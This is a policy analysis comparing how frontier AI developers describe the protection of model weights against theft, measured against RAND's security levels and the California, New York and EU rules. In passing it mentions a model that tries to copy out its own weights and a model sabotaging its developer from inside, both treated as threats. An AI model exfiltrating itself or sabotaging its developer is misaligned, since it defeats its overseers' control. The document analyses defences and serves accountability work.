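Google acknowledges that a model that greatly helps cyberattackers "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", but it decides against security designed to stop such actors because it expects defenders to adapt after a theft. This argument is strongest for a released model, which defenders can also use to find and fix their own weaknesses. It is weaker if a state secretly copies an unreleased model, because defenders would have neither the model nor any warning. OpenAI was more cautious in August, when it tightened its weight security because of Astra, an unreleased model.

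In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 from OpenBrain, which has SL3 security at the time. Agent-2 would reach Google's capability level for accelerating AI research, though probably not the one for automating it. Google recommends only SL3 for such a model.

Google would reply that models speed up research when they are built into a company's workflows, so a thief with only the weights gains less. This argument has some merit, and it fits RAND's distinction between weights and research methods. But a state with a capable domestic AI company could build its own workflows, so the argument is much stronger for theft by a criminal gang than for theft by China.

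Google's acceleration level describes a model that "has been used" to speed up progress, so a model reaches it only after its weights have become valuable. Google sets its alert thresholds only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, and says it may choose specific protections when a model reaches a critical level. That may be soon enough for background checks, but it is too late for the separate installations in RAND's SL4 benchmark unless Google has already started building them for other reasons.

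The full assessment against the critical levels is also due before a model's first external release, so a model that Google kept for itself would have no such deadline. Google says it assesses risk throughout development "as appropriate" and may use its own research progress as evidence. It also reviews high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, once it knows a model has crossed the relevant threshold. So Google might well notice an Agent-2 of its own, but the framework largely lets it decide when to assess its models.

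### What Google has said about its Gemini models

In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in an archive of company policies. Google's framework therefore did not recommend a security level based on that result.

Google DeepMind's more recent *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work are becoming automated with people still involved. This is almost a negation of the acceleration level's definition, so Google presumably does not think Argon calls for SL3 on those grounds.

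The same report's chapter on safety and security mitigations has sections on training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch, controls on AI systems, and trusted access. None of them has a heading on weight security. The report has headings for independent outside testing in each misuse area (weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation). Like OpenAI, Google gives the model's abilities more prominence than the security of its weights.

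Argon is no longer Google's strongest model. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced its successor, Carbon, on October 28 and described its cybersecurity abilities as state-of-the-art. Google made Carbon generally available on November 10. Carbon is presumably closer to the critical level for cyberattacks than Gemini 3.1 Pro was, or past it. Carbon was not yet in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's published summaries, when the newest Gemini entry there was dated November 5.

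Even if Google clearly announced that a model had crossed a critical level, readers would have to infer how well Google protects it. They would need to look up the matching security level in the framework and assume that Google had applied that level rather than one of the exceptions.

Outside estimates help only a little. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter post, puts frontier AI companies in general at roughly SL3. If that is true of Google, its security already exceeds the level it recommends for misuse and meets the level it recommends for faster research, but would need to improve before it had a model that could automate that research.

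### Is strong security worth little unless everyone adopts it?

In its 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind called security a "collective-action problem" because one company's precautions protect society much less if other companies don't take them. Version 3.1 of the framework goes further, saying the recommended levels have limited social value unless the entire field applies them. Google repeats the point next to SL4, the most expensive level. Anthropic makes a similar argument about acting alone.

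Google is right if, for example, it and four other companies have equally capable models, and a state that tries to steal all five has a 50 percent chance of success with each, independently of the others. The state then has about a 97 percent chance of getting at least one model. If Google pays for expensive security that cuts its own risk to 5 percent, and the other four companies do nothing, that chance only falls to about 94 percent.

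If only Google has the model, the same investment cuts the chance of theft from 50 percent to 5 percent. The argument is therefore weakest for the leading company, and the first company to automate AI research will lead, at least for a while. Both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* concern a theft from the leader. As the leader, Google would also keep much of the benefit of its own security, because a theft would take away its lead.

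The argument also becomes circular when Google combines it with the exception for matching other companies' protection. If every company judged its security adequate because it was no worse than its rivals', they could all stay at the lowest level any of them had chosen. Google could avoid this by promising to reach SL4 by a certain date if named competitors made the same promise. Instead, it recommends that everyone do so, and does not say what it will do if they agree or refuse.

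Still, a published minimum has some value as a step toward cooperation. A regulator or industry group that wanted a common standard could start from Google's table, but not from OpenAI's list of controls.

### What Google tells a reader who asks the five questions

Google describes attackers more specifically than OpenAI does. It names insiders and well-resourced non-state actors for 2+, cites RAND's OC3 when discussing weapons, and mentions states when discussing cyberattacks. It also counts a model that tries to copy out its own weights as an attacker, though it acknowledges that RAND did not design its scale for that case. For SL3 and SL4, readers have to look up the attackers in RAND's report.

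Google's framework states security levels that clearly apply to model weights, but it states them for hypothetical models. It does not connect any level to Gemini.

Google's framework describes its controls in less detail than OpenAI's does. It lists measures that SL2+ "may include, for example", and gives SL3 and SL4 one footnote each. It does not state how many people have access to the weights or set a limit on outgoing data. A New York court might find this harder to accept as a description "in detail" than OpenAI's two pages.

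The evidence is mainly a statement that Google's security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing and other assessments, and that Google improves it in response. Google does not say who carries out the tests, whether they cover the systems that hold unreleased weights, or what they have found. The GovAI reviewer criticized the framework for relying on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. If a model reached a critical level and posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, Google would "aim to share" information with governments, but it makes no similar offer to the public.

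The levels are goals rather than descriptions of Google's current security. Google says only that its overall security "may commonly exceed" them, which would be true whether it exceeded them in most cases or in a few. It lists background checks among the possible additions at 2+, but elsewhere, in a passage on staff who might misuse a model, it describes them as part of its existing baseline. So at least some of what 2+ calls for seems to be in place already.

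## Anthropic's framework: named attackers and a dispute over insiders

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has specified publicly which attackers it tries to stop, more precisely than OpenAI or Google has, and has also named those it does not try to stop. It made these disclosures under a voluntary policy, but the document that binds it under California's law is a separate one.

### The compliance framework and the voluntary policy

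Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), the company was the first major AI developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. Its older *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, would remain voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be. SB 53's requirement that a company follow its own framework therefore applies to the Frontier Compliance Framework. A lie in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* could still violate the law's ban on misleading statements, but dropping a plan from it probably would not.

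The announcement's only statement about weight security is that the framework "covers how we protect model weights and respond to safety incidents". It names no attacker, level, control or test. Anthropic put the full text on its trust portal, a website about its security and compliance, where readers could at first view the pages but not easily download or copy them. A page that anyone can open may meet SB 53's requirement to publish conspicuously, but this format makes it hard to compare versions.

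The comparison matters because the text keeps changing. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' safety policies and checked whether the developers had announced each change. Anthropic issued four versions of the compliance framework between December 2025 and July 2026 and withdrew the first three from the portal. The latest version includes an itemized list of changes, which is more than SB 53 requires, but readers who did not save the earlier versions cannot check the list.

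Zhu also found that Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits from the voluntary policy to the compliance framework when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic did not mention where they had gone when it explained the rewrite. The move may have strengthened those commitments, since California's Attorney General can enforce only the framework. It is also relevant to the question about evidence, because it shows that the framework covers audits. The announcement does not help answer the other four questions.

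### Who the ASL-3 standard is meant to stop

Anthropic's fullest public account of its weight security, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), is older than either law. It appeared in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4. An AI Safety Level (ASL) is Anthropic's term for a set of safeguards, and ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. The ASL-3 security standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

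The standard covers attacks by politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, "internal employees", and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build novel attacks. Anthropic excludes them because it expects further testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they can already do.

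A note attached to "internal employees" takes back part of what the list grants. It divides the risk from insiders into two kinds:

- Basic insiders have no access to the systems that process model weights, whether standing or temporary. The standard covers them.
- Sophisticated insiders have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. The standard does not cover them.

So Anthropic promised protection only from the employees who would find theft hardest. This was a late change. Until May 14, 2025, the company had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

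Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 addresses. The first danger is that a model might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger requires many people to have an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. This is a reasonable estimate of likelihood, but a single thief who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model at once.

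The second danger comes from models that automate AI research. Anthropic wrote that these threats generally do not depend on stolen weights, because it was worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* take nearly the opposite view, that a model's ability to do AI research is the main reason a state would steal it.

Anthropic names the attackers that ASL-3 covers, so a reader can place the standard roughly on RAND's scale. It is more demanding than SL2 because it covers organized crime, but it falls short of SL3 because it excludes insiders who work with the weights. That puts it near Google's Security Level 2+. The theft in *AI 2027* would be out of scope both because the thieves work for a state that has singled out the company and because they use an insider's access.

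### The controls Anthropic describes

Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls under ASL-3 and described a handful of them in some detail. It considers the most unusual to be the limits on outgoing traffic, which restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. It called them "preliminary" and gave no figure. It expected to tighten them over time and thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on isolated networks.

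The second main control is approval by two people. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's authorization, and the permission expires automatically. OpenAI also lists multi-party approval but does not specify which actions need it. Anthropic does, and its control would hinder many of the sophisticated insiders that the standard excludes, though Anthropic does not promise that its defenses will stop them.

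Company devices run only approved software, and some changes to sensitive code need extra review. Security staff made up 5.2 percent of employees, just over the 5 percent RAND suggests for SL3, although Anthropic's count includes "security-adjacent" roles.

The evidence is thinner. Anthropic lists four certifications, including the two that OpenAI lists, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. It used simulated attacks and unnamed outside penetration testers. It also disclosed that outside auditors had reviewed its initial design and suggested important improvements, but not what those were. Among the work still to do, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". This admission is useful because readers cannot tell from OpenAI's list whether OpenAI's controls have exceptions.

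### The cloud providers' staff

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its commitment to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, one of the attackers on its own list. Anthropic had made no exception for teams at the companies that host its models. Customers can use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights are presumably in those companies' data centers. Habryka thought that a competent team with a senior executive's backing could get at the weights there.

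Habryka did not think the exclusion for about ten very capable groups covered cloud companies, because a cloud company would not need state backing or novel attacks to reach machines in its own buildings. If Amazon and Google counted as such groups, he argued, many more than ten organizations would.

He did not think Anthropic had been especially reckless. He guessed there was about a 50 percent chance that one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would decide within a year that an attempt was worth the risk. He wanted the policy's wording and Anthropic's practice to match.

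Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added by email that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, made the same point publicly. He read "insider" as anyone with authorized access, citing a US government definition that seemed to support him. On that reading, people at a cloud provider who had such access were sophisticated insiders, so the standard did not cover them.

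### The meaning of "insider"

Anthropic had defined two kinds of insider but not the word "insider" itself. If it means only Anthropic's staff, an espionage team at Amazon is an outside attacker and the promise applies to it, but if it also includes people at partner companies, the promise may not apply.

A second problem with Karnofsky's reading was that the note defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", which could include a great many data-center workers. Karnofsky had assumed that it meant people authorized to access the weights themselves. He doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had that authority, and after asking around he was still unsure why Anthropic had worded the note as it did. Habryka replied that this narrower meaning revived his objection, because most people who could get to the machines are not authorized to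 access the weights. They would therefore not be sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic would have to be protected against them. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but said he was not personally confident of that.

Habryka's reading of the text seems better. Anthropic attached the note to the words "internal employees". The standard has a separate requirement for models that run in a partner's environment, and the May 2025 report classifies attacks on cloud providers as supply chain attacks, not insider risk. A commenter who searched RAND's 2024 report found that its references to insiders also almost always mean employees.

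Karnofsky's argument about the danger was stronger. His main concern with models of that ability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and an executive at a large cloud company who stole a model would be very different from them. That is a reason to add an exception for cloud providers to the policy, which was Habryka's first suggestion, but it does not show that the policy already had one.

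None of this proves that Anthropic broke its promise, because no outsider could find out whether the cloud providers' defenses would have held. But Habryka could make a specific allegation and get two specific answers because Anthropic had named the attackers it was defending against. Nobody could bring a similar complaint against OpenAI's list of controls, which mentions no outside attacker, or against Google's levels, which Google does not connect to any of its models.

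The dispute concerned a voluntary policy and took place six weeks before SB 53 came into force. The statute avoids the problem by referring to "internal or external parties", but it only requires a company to describe its practices against such people, not to stop them.

Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer text in the next version. He also concluded from the episode that the policy's level of specific detail was "unlikely to be a good idea", since it is hard to know in advance what will reduce risk the most. The next version, released three months later, did not list which attackers were in or out of scope. Version 3.4 mentions "malicious employees and other insiders", which suggests that some insiders are not employees, but it still does not define "insider".

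### SL4 as advice to the industry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In February, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with separate columns for the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. RAND's SL4 appears only in the industry recommendations.

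| What a model can do | Weight security Anthropic recommends to the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Roughly SL4, depending on the attackers | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses |
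| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Roughly SL4, plus protection from insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive | Research projects on extreme security, and close monitoring of its AI development |

The wording comes from version 3.4, from July 2026, but the security recommendations have hardly changed since version 3.0. In the last row, Anthropic wants developers to show that theft, even by teams backed by "top-tier states", would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. SL4 may not be enough for that, since only SL5 is meant to withstand such states' top-priority operations.

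Anthropic's main reason for the change is that overall risk depends on every developer. If one company paused to build strong protections while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose influence. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It also found that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid, and now prefers to ask developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe.

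For weight security, the first reason has the same weakness as Google's version, because it hardly applies to the company with the best model. Unlike Google, Anthropic addresses this case. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that passes the threshold in the last row, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument along the lines of its recommendations. It also promises to match its competitors' overall safety if all those with such models can show that they have contained the risk. These are real promises, but Anthropic decides whether the conditions hold, and it expects that it will often lack the information to tell. The most likely case falls between these two, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless, and Anthropic has not committed to SL4 in that case.

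Critics focus on how little the policy still requires of Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company had almost no meaningful commitments left about decisions to release models. He complained that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. His criticism seems right about SL4, which Anthropic can recommend for years without reaching. It is less fair to the policy's reporting rules, which are fairly detailed.

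Zhu's figures give the critics some support. Of the 86 material changes Zhu counted between versions 2.2 and 3.0, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 added something new. Anthropic did not mention 27 of the changes, even in general terms, when it explained the revision. Zhu used Claude models to help classify the changes, and no second person independently checked the results, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall direction of the changes.

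Under version 3.4, a model passes the threshold in the last row of the table if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes in large part from automated research. Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models and not what it has seen from current ones. Anthropic recommends security of roughly SL4 for a developer in this position, but the press report of December 2026 put Anthropic itself at or just below SL3.

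### Risk reports and the security roadmap

Version 3.0 created two new kinds of document that could show how large this gap is. In a risk report, published every three to six months, Anthropic must describe its current security measures for each model it covers and discuss their effectiveness. Anthropic must also discuss whether it has passed any of the thresholds in its recommendations and, where relevant, whether it is meeting the matching standards. A risk report that covers November 2026 should therefore address whether Anthropic's security is close to SL4.

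The reports from early 2026 confirm the limits of ASL-3. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) summarizes two of them, a February report on sabotage and a later update on the model Claude Mythos Preview. Both list mostly the same controls as the May 2025 account, including limits on outgoing traffic and approval by more than one person for the most sensitive assets. In both, Anthropic claims protection only against non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. It thus told readers plainly that it was not claiming to stop a state. Neither OpenAI nor Google has made a similar statement about its current models.

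Anthropic may redact these reports. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose that each redaction exists and try to justify it briefly, much as SB 53 requires for frameworks. At least 200 employees must see the full text. If a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the redactions keep outsiders from judging the risk, an independent reviewer must read the full report and comment publicly. The reviewer must be an expert in testing models for dangerous abilities but need not know how to break into a network, and reading a company's account of its defenses does not test them as an attack would.

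The second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals with target dates. Anthropic (2026) last updated it on October 19. Its main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 1, 2027. In October, Anthropic added the physical security of data centers to this goal because it is building more of its own. Having its own data centers may eventually make Anthropic less dependent on the cloud providers in Habryka's argument, but it will then have to guard the buildings itself.

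The roadmap also shows that Anthropic changed its mind about isolated networks. In May 2026, it doubted that they were feasible within one or two years. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that by October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some finished models in isolated environments in the near future. The prototype mostly tested how much productivity researchers would lose, and Anthropic postponed work on the corresponding physical security. The update does not report the size of that loss, though a rival or a regulator could learn a lot from it, since harm to research is the usual argument against isolation.

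The roadmap is weakest on dates. In it, Anthropic wrote that its systems might automate research as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have reached most of its goals by then. But the deadline for the main security goal is after early 2027, and almost eight months after the filing in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The roadmap contains no promise to reach SL4 by any date, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

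### The five questions, document by document

| Question | ASL-3 report, May 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Risk reports and roadmap, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which attackers? | Named, both in and out of scope | Small teams, well-resourced groups, top-tier states and insiders, in the recommendations | Non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders; not states |
| Which level? | ASL-3, which falls between SL2 and SL3 | Roughly SL4, for the industry | ASL-3 for current models |
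| Which controls? | Several in detail, including limits on outgoing traffic, but no figure for those limits or for the number of people with access | Few | Much the same as in 2025 |
| What evidence? | Certifications and unnamed testers; no results | Rules for outside review of some risk reports | Progress on goals, judged by Anthropic |
| Present or goal? | Present, with some controls unfinished | A floor at ASL-3; SL4 as an aspiration | Present controls in the reports, goals in the roadmap |

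Anthropic answers the first question better than the other two companies, and it is the only one whose statements about its current models can be converted, even loosely, to RAND's scale. But the answers in the table come from documents that it regards as voluntary. It could make them binding by copying the list of attackers into the compliance framework and defining "insider" there. It has shown some support for stricter rules. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights should count as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt.

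## The frameworks of Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

None of these four companies states a security level for any of its current models. Microsoft comes closest, since it names the attackers it intends to stop and cites RAND's scale. In June 2026, xAI dropped its claim that its security would keep out criminals. Amazon describes its controls in more detail than OpenAI does but says little about attackers. Meta promises the least, partly because it publishes the weights of some models.

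### Are these the companies' SB 53 frameworks?

Only Microsoft mentions the state laws in its current framework. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shares its title with OpenAI's, dates from February 2026 and applies to any model covered by SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the EU's AI Act. Microsoft revised it partly in response to those laws, so it probably serves as the company's SB 53 framework, though Microsoft doesn't say so explicitly.

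xAI (2025) stated in the December 30, 2025 version of its framework that the framework complied with SB 53. The version that took effect on June 30 (xAI, 2026) omits that statement, takes its vocabulary from the European code of practice, and has no change log. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification for material changes, which xAI may have done elsewhere.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2 of April 7, 2026, is very probably the company's SB 53 framework. It doesn't mention the law but closely resembles it. Meta uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, promises to explain redactions and plans to send authorities summaries of the risks from internal use.

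Amazon is the hardest case. It presents its undated *Frontier Model Safety Framework* as a response to voluntary commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, quoted the same wording in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in December 2025, so the text predates SB 53's effective date. In a submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon says it uses its own framework to classify the risks of its Nova models.

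Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are far above SB 53's revenue threshold, so their coverage depends on whether each has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. None of them discloses its training compute in its framework. Coverage is least certain for Microsoft and Amazon, which also sell access to models that other companies trained, because hosting a model doesn't make a company its developer. If Amazon hasn't trained a model that large, SB 53 doesn't require it to follow its framework.

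### Promises about attackers

Microsoft rates the risk of its most advanced models as low, medium, high or critical. It promises that a high-risk model will have security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which nearly matches RAND's definition of SL3. The measures include encrypting the weights, giving access only to core research, safety and security teams, and hiring outsiders "where appropriate" to simulate theft attempts. Microsoft promises its strongest safeguards for critical-risk models but says these need further work. They will "likely" include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on outgoing bandwidth, a measure from RAND's SL4 benchmark.

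Microsoft also uses RAND's levels as a "benchmark" for protecting unreleased weights, but does not choose one. More usefully, it plans to publish each model's risk rating. A reader who saw that a model was rated high could infer which attackers its security was supposed to stop. This requires fewer inferences than Google's framework does, although Microsoft has some discretion over the rating. For instance, it can consider how much a model adds to what people can already do with openly available models.

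A single theft by a criminal gang wouldn't necessarily break Microsoft's promise, because the promise covers only "most" gangs. Microsoft would more clearly break it if a test team used ordinary criminal methods to take the weights of a high-risk model and the company didn't fix the weakness.

xAI's earlier claim was bolder. In December 2025, xAI wrote that its security was sufficient to prevent critical model information from being "stolen by a motivated non-state actor". METR quotes the same claim from xAI's August 2025 policy. One successful theft by a gang would have disproved it, whatever xAI had believed beforehand. The claim was roughly the part of SL3 that concerns outsiders, but xAI listed only three practices in support: encryption, access based on job roles and real-time monitoring. A company at SL2 would have all three.

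In June xAI replaced this claim with a promise to maintain a "documented Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its defenses are meant to stop, including insiders and "state-sponsored actors". xAI would break this promise if it had no such document, left states out of it or went a year without reviewing it, but not if a foreign intelligence service stole all its models. xAI doesn't promise to publish the goal, and it doesn't distinguish routine state operations from top-priority ones.

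xAI gives no reason for the change. It may have reassessed its security, or its lawyers may have noticed how easily a theft could disprove the old wording.

The new text cites two outside standards. xAI says it based its security on NIST SP 800-171, a US government catalog for contractors who handle sensitive but unclassified information, and that it supports this with SOC 2 Type II audits. xAI could base its security on the catalog without meeting every requirement, and NIST covers defense against advanced attackers, such as states, in a separate supplement, SP 800-172. Still, an auditor could compare xAI's systems with the catalog, which is impossible with a phrase like "appropriate information security standards", which xAI also uses.

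In the week that Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported that xAI had not followed the safety policy it had at the time, which is some reason to compare the company's conduct with its documents.

### Amazon's controls

Unlike xAI in its old claim, Amazon gives many facts that an auditor could check but doesn't say which attackers its controls would stop. It trains models on isolated networks, encrypts model data and keeps the keys in a certified management system. Engineers need the right permission group, a company-managed device and a hardware token to reach a model. Amazon checks employees' backgrounds where the law allows, watches for unusual access, and requires two people for every code change and for more sensitive operations.

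Amazon's servers also use Nitro, custom hardware that the company says prevents its own staff from accessing a running machine. Amazon links to a public report on Nitro by the security firm NCC Group, and is the only one of the four companies to identify an outside reviewer of its security. Nitro is relevant to Oliver Habryka's concern that an espionage team at a cloud provider could steal Claude's weights. If it works as described, a data-center technician would find stealing them very hard. But NCC Group's design review did not test Nitro against a team with a senior executive's support, which might be able to change the system itself. Nitro also would not stop a researcher with legitimate access to the weights from stealing them.

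Amazon writes that Nitro provides "confidential computing properties", which sounds like RAND's SL4 benchmark. But Amazon doesn't claim to meet all of RAND's conditions for confidential computing. Amazon also encrypts "local, temporary copies of model data" that staff use in experiments. If these copies include weights on employees' laptops, Amazon would fall short of the SL2 benchmark in that respect.

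Most of this describes current practice. For models that cross its danger thresholds, Amazon says it is developing "more advanced security approaches", which it doesn't describe. It promises not to deploy such a model without adequate safeguards, but could continue to develop it, so METR leaves Amazon off its list of developers that have conditions for halting development.

Amazon's account of its security would be wrong if an engineer reached a model without a hardware token, but a theft by a state would not contradict it. Amazon also says it built its cloud to be the world's most secure, which is probably too vague for anyone to disprove. If the RAISE Act covers Amazon, though, the company's three-page security appendix would be easier to defend as a description "in detail" than the passages from Meta, xAI or Microsoft.

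### What Meta promises for closed models

Meta weakened its limits on access in April. According to the passages that METR preserved, its previous framework restricted access to a critical-risk model to "a small number of experts" and to a high-risk model to "a core research team". Meta now promises only to "initiate protocols for heightened access controls". In the change log, it mentions security processes that match each risk level, but not the removal of the two limits. Neither limit included a number, but giving a thousand people access would plainly have contradicted "a small number of experts", while "heightened" requires only that access be tighter than before. Meta may have had a practical reason for the change, since it writes that strictly limiting access to the weights is incompatible with active development, which needs a broader team.

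Meta also promises to protect critical-risk models from theft and tampering only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". It attaches no such condition to high-risk models, so its wording is weaker for the more dangerous models. If accused of guarding a critical-risk model badly, Meta could answer that better security would have cost too much.

The framework's only statement about Meta's present security is that the company maintains a "baseline of controls" against internal and external attackers for models "we release under this Framework". Meta doesn't say what the baseline contains. It defines a "closed release" as offering a model in its products without publishing the weights, and an "internal deployment" as use of a model only by its staff. Read literally, the statement therefore leaves out models that never leave the company. This may be careless drafting,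 and Meta's rules for high-risk and critical-risk models still apply to these models.

Meta makes one promise that SB 53 doesn't require, which is to publish a report with an overview of its weight security alongside each closed or open release. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced such a report for its model Muse Spark. Readers could use these overviews to follow changes from one model to the next, but Meta will publish them only when it releases a model.

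### How open release changes the duty

If Meta plans to publish a model's weights, SB 53's clause on weight security applies to them until the day of publication. After that, the weights count as released under either reading of the statute. A developer that published all its models would have little to describe and would risk theft only before each release.

Meta says it may train test versions of a model that never refuse a request. These would stay private, as would any unpublished versions from earlier in training. Guarding the test versions matters less once the main model is public, because anyone can then remove its safeguards with further training. Meta accounts for this by testing models intended for open release against adversaries who can retrain them. SB 53 also addresses the dangers of open weights through its provisions on assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.

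For models of moderate or lower risk, Meta says that security will "depend on the deployment strategy", but a company may not know whether it will publish a model until it has finished testing it. If Meta guards a model lightly because it expects to publish the weights, and late tests show that the model is too dangerous to release, a thief may already have a copy. Testing during training reduces this risk, but it would be safer to protect every model as if it will stay closed until the company decides to publish it, which Meta doesn't promise to do.

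### What outside reviewers score

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers but not Microsoft or Amazon. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered public documents and companies' survey answers up to June 3, 2026. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights for the 37 indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the results for the five graded companies whose frameworks appear in this and earlier sections.

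| Company | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | C- | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |

None of the 37 indicators is specifically about weight security. It would presumably count toward "risk treatment", one of four indicators behind the grade for safety frameworks, but the institute doesn't publish a separate score for it. The institute's key recommendations to the nine companies don't mention weight security either. xAI's current framework came out after the cutoff, so its D is based on older evidence. That grade is only slightly above the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received for safety frameworks, mainly because of Chinese regulation, without having published one.

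The reviewers' material can also omit what a company has disclosed. For the previous index, in winter 2025, the institute prepared an evidence sheet titled *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security*. Its entries for Meta and xAI omit weight security, although Meta already had its limits on access and xAI claimed it could stop non-state thieves. In another part of that index, Future of Life Institute (2025) rated whether companies had carried out their frameworks, but relied partly on the companies' own survey answers.

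In its December 2025 comparison, METR checked twelve policies for nine common elements and found weight security in eleven, all but that of the South Korean company Naver. METR recorded only whether each policy mentions the subject and didn't score the companies, so NVIDIA's one sentence about restricting access and having "rigorous security protocols" counts the same as Amazon's long appendix. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have since replaced the versions METR used.

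Neither organization tested any company's defenses. A developer could therefore raise its Future of Life Institute grade by writing a better document, and one with excellent security but a vague document might score badly. The security reviews reported by the *Financial Times* seem to have examined the defenses themselves, but covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's comparison is more useful as an archive, because readers can see from its quotations what Meta and xAI removed.

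## The European code of practice and proposals for fuller disclosure

A company that signs the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must tell the regulator, but not the public, which attackers it intends to stop. Neither California nor New York requires companies to specify this. The remaining dispute is over whether the public should also be told, and who should check what companies report.

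### A security goal that names attackers

Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. The code sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Following it is optional, and the Commission was due to start enforcing those duties on August 2, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones.

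In Commitment 6 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories promise to protect their models adequately against theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release. They must first define a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders, "non-state external threats" and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and may do later.

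The code's glossary defines a non-state external threat as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, nearly the same terms RAND uses for its OC3 crime syndicate.

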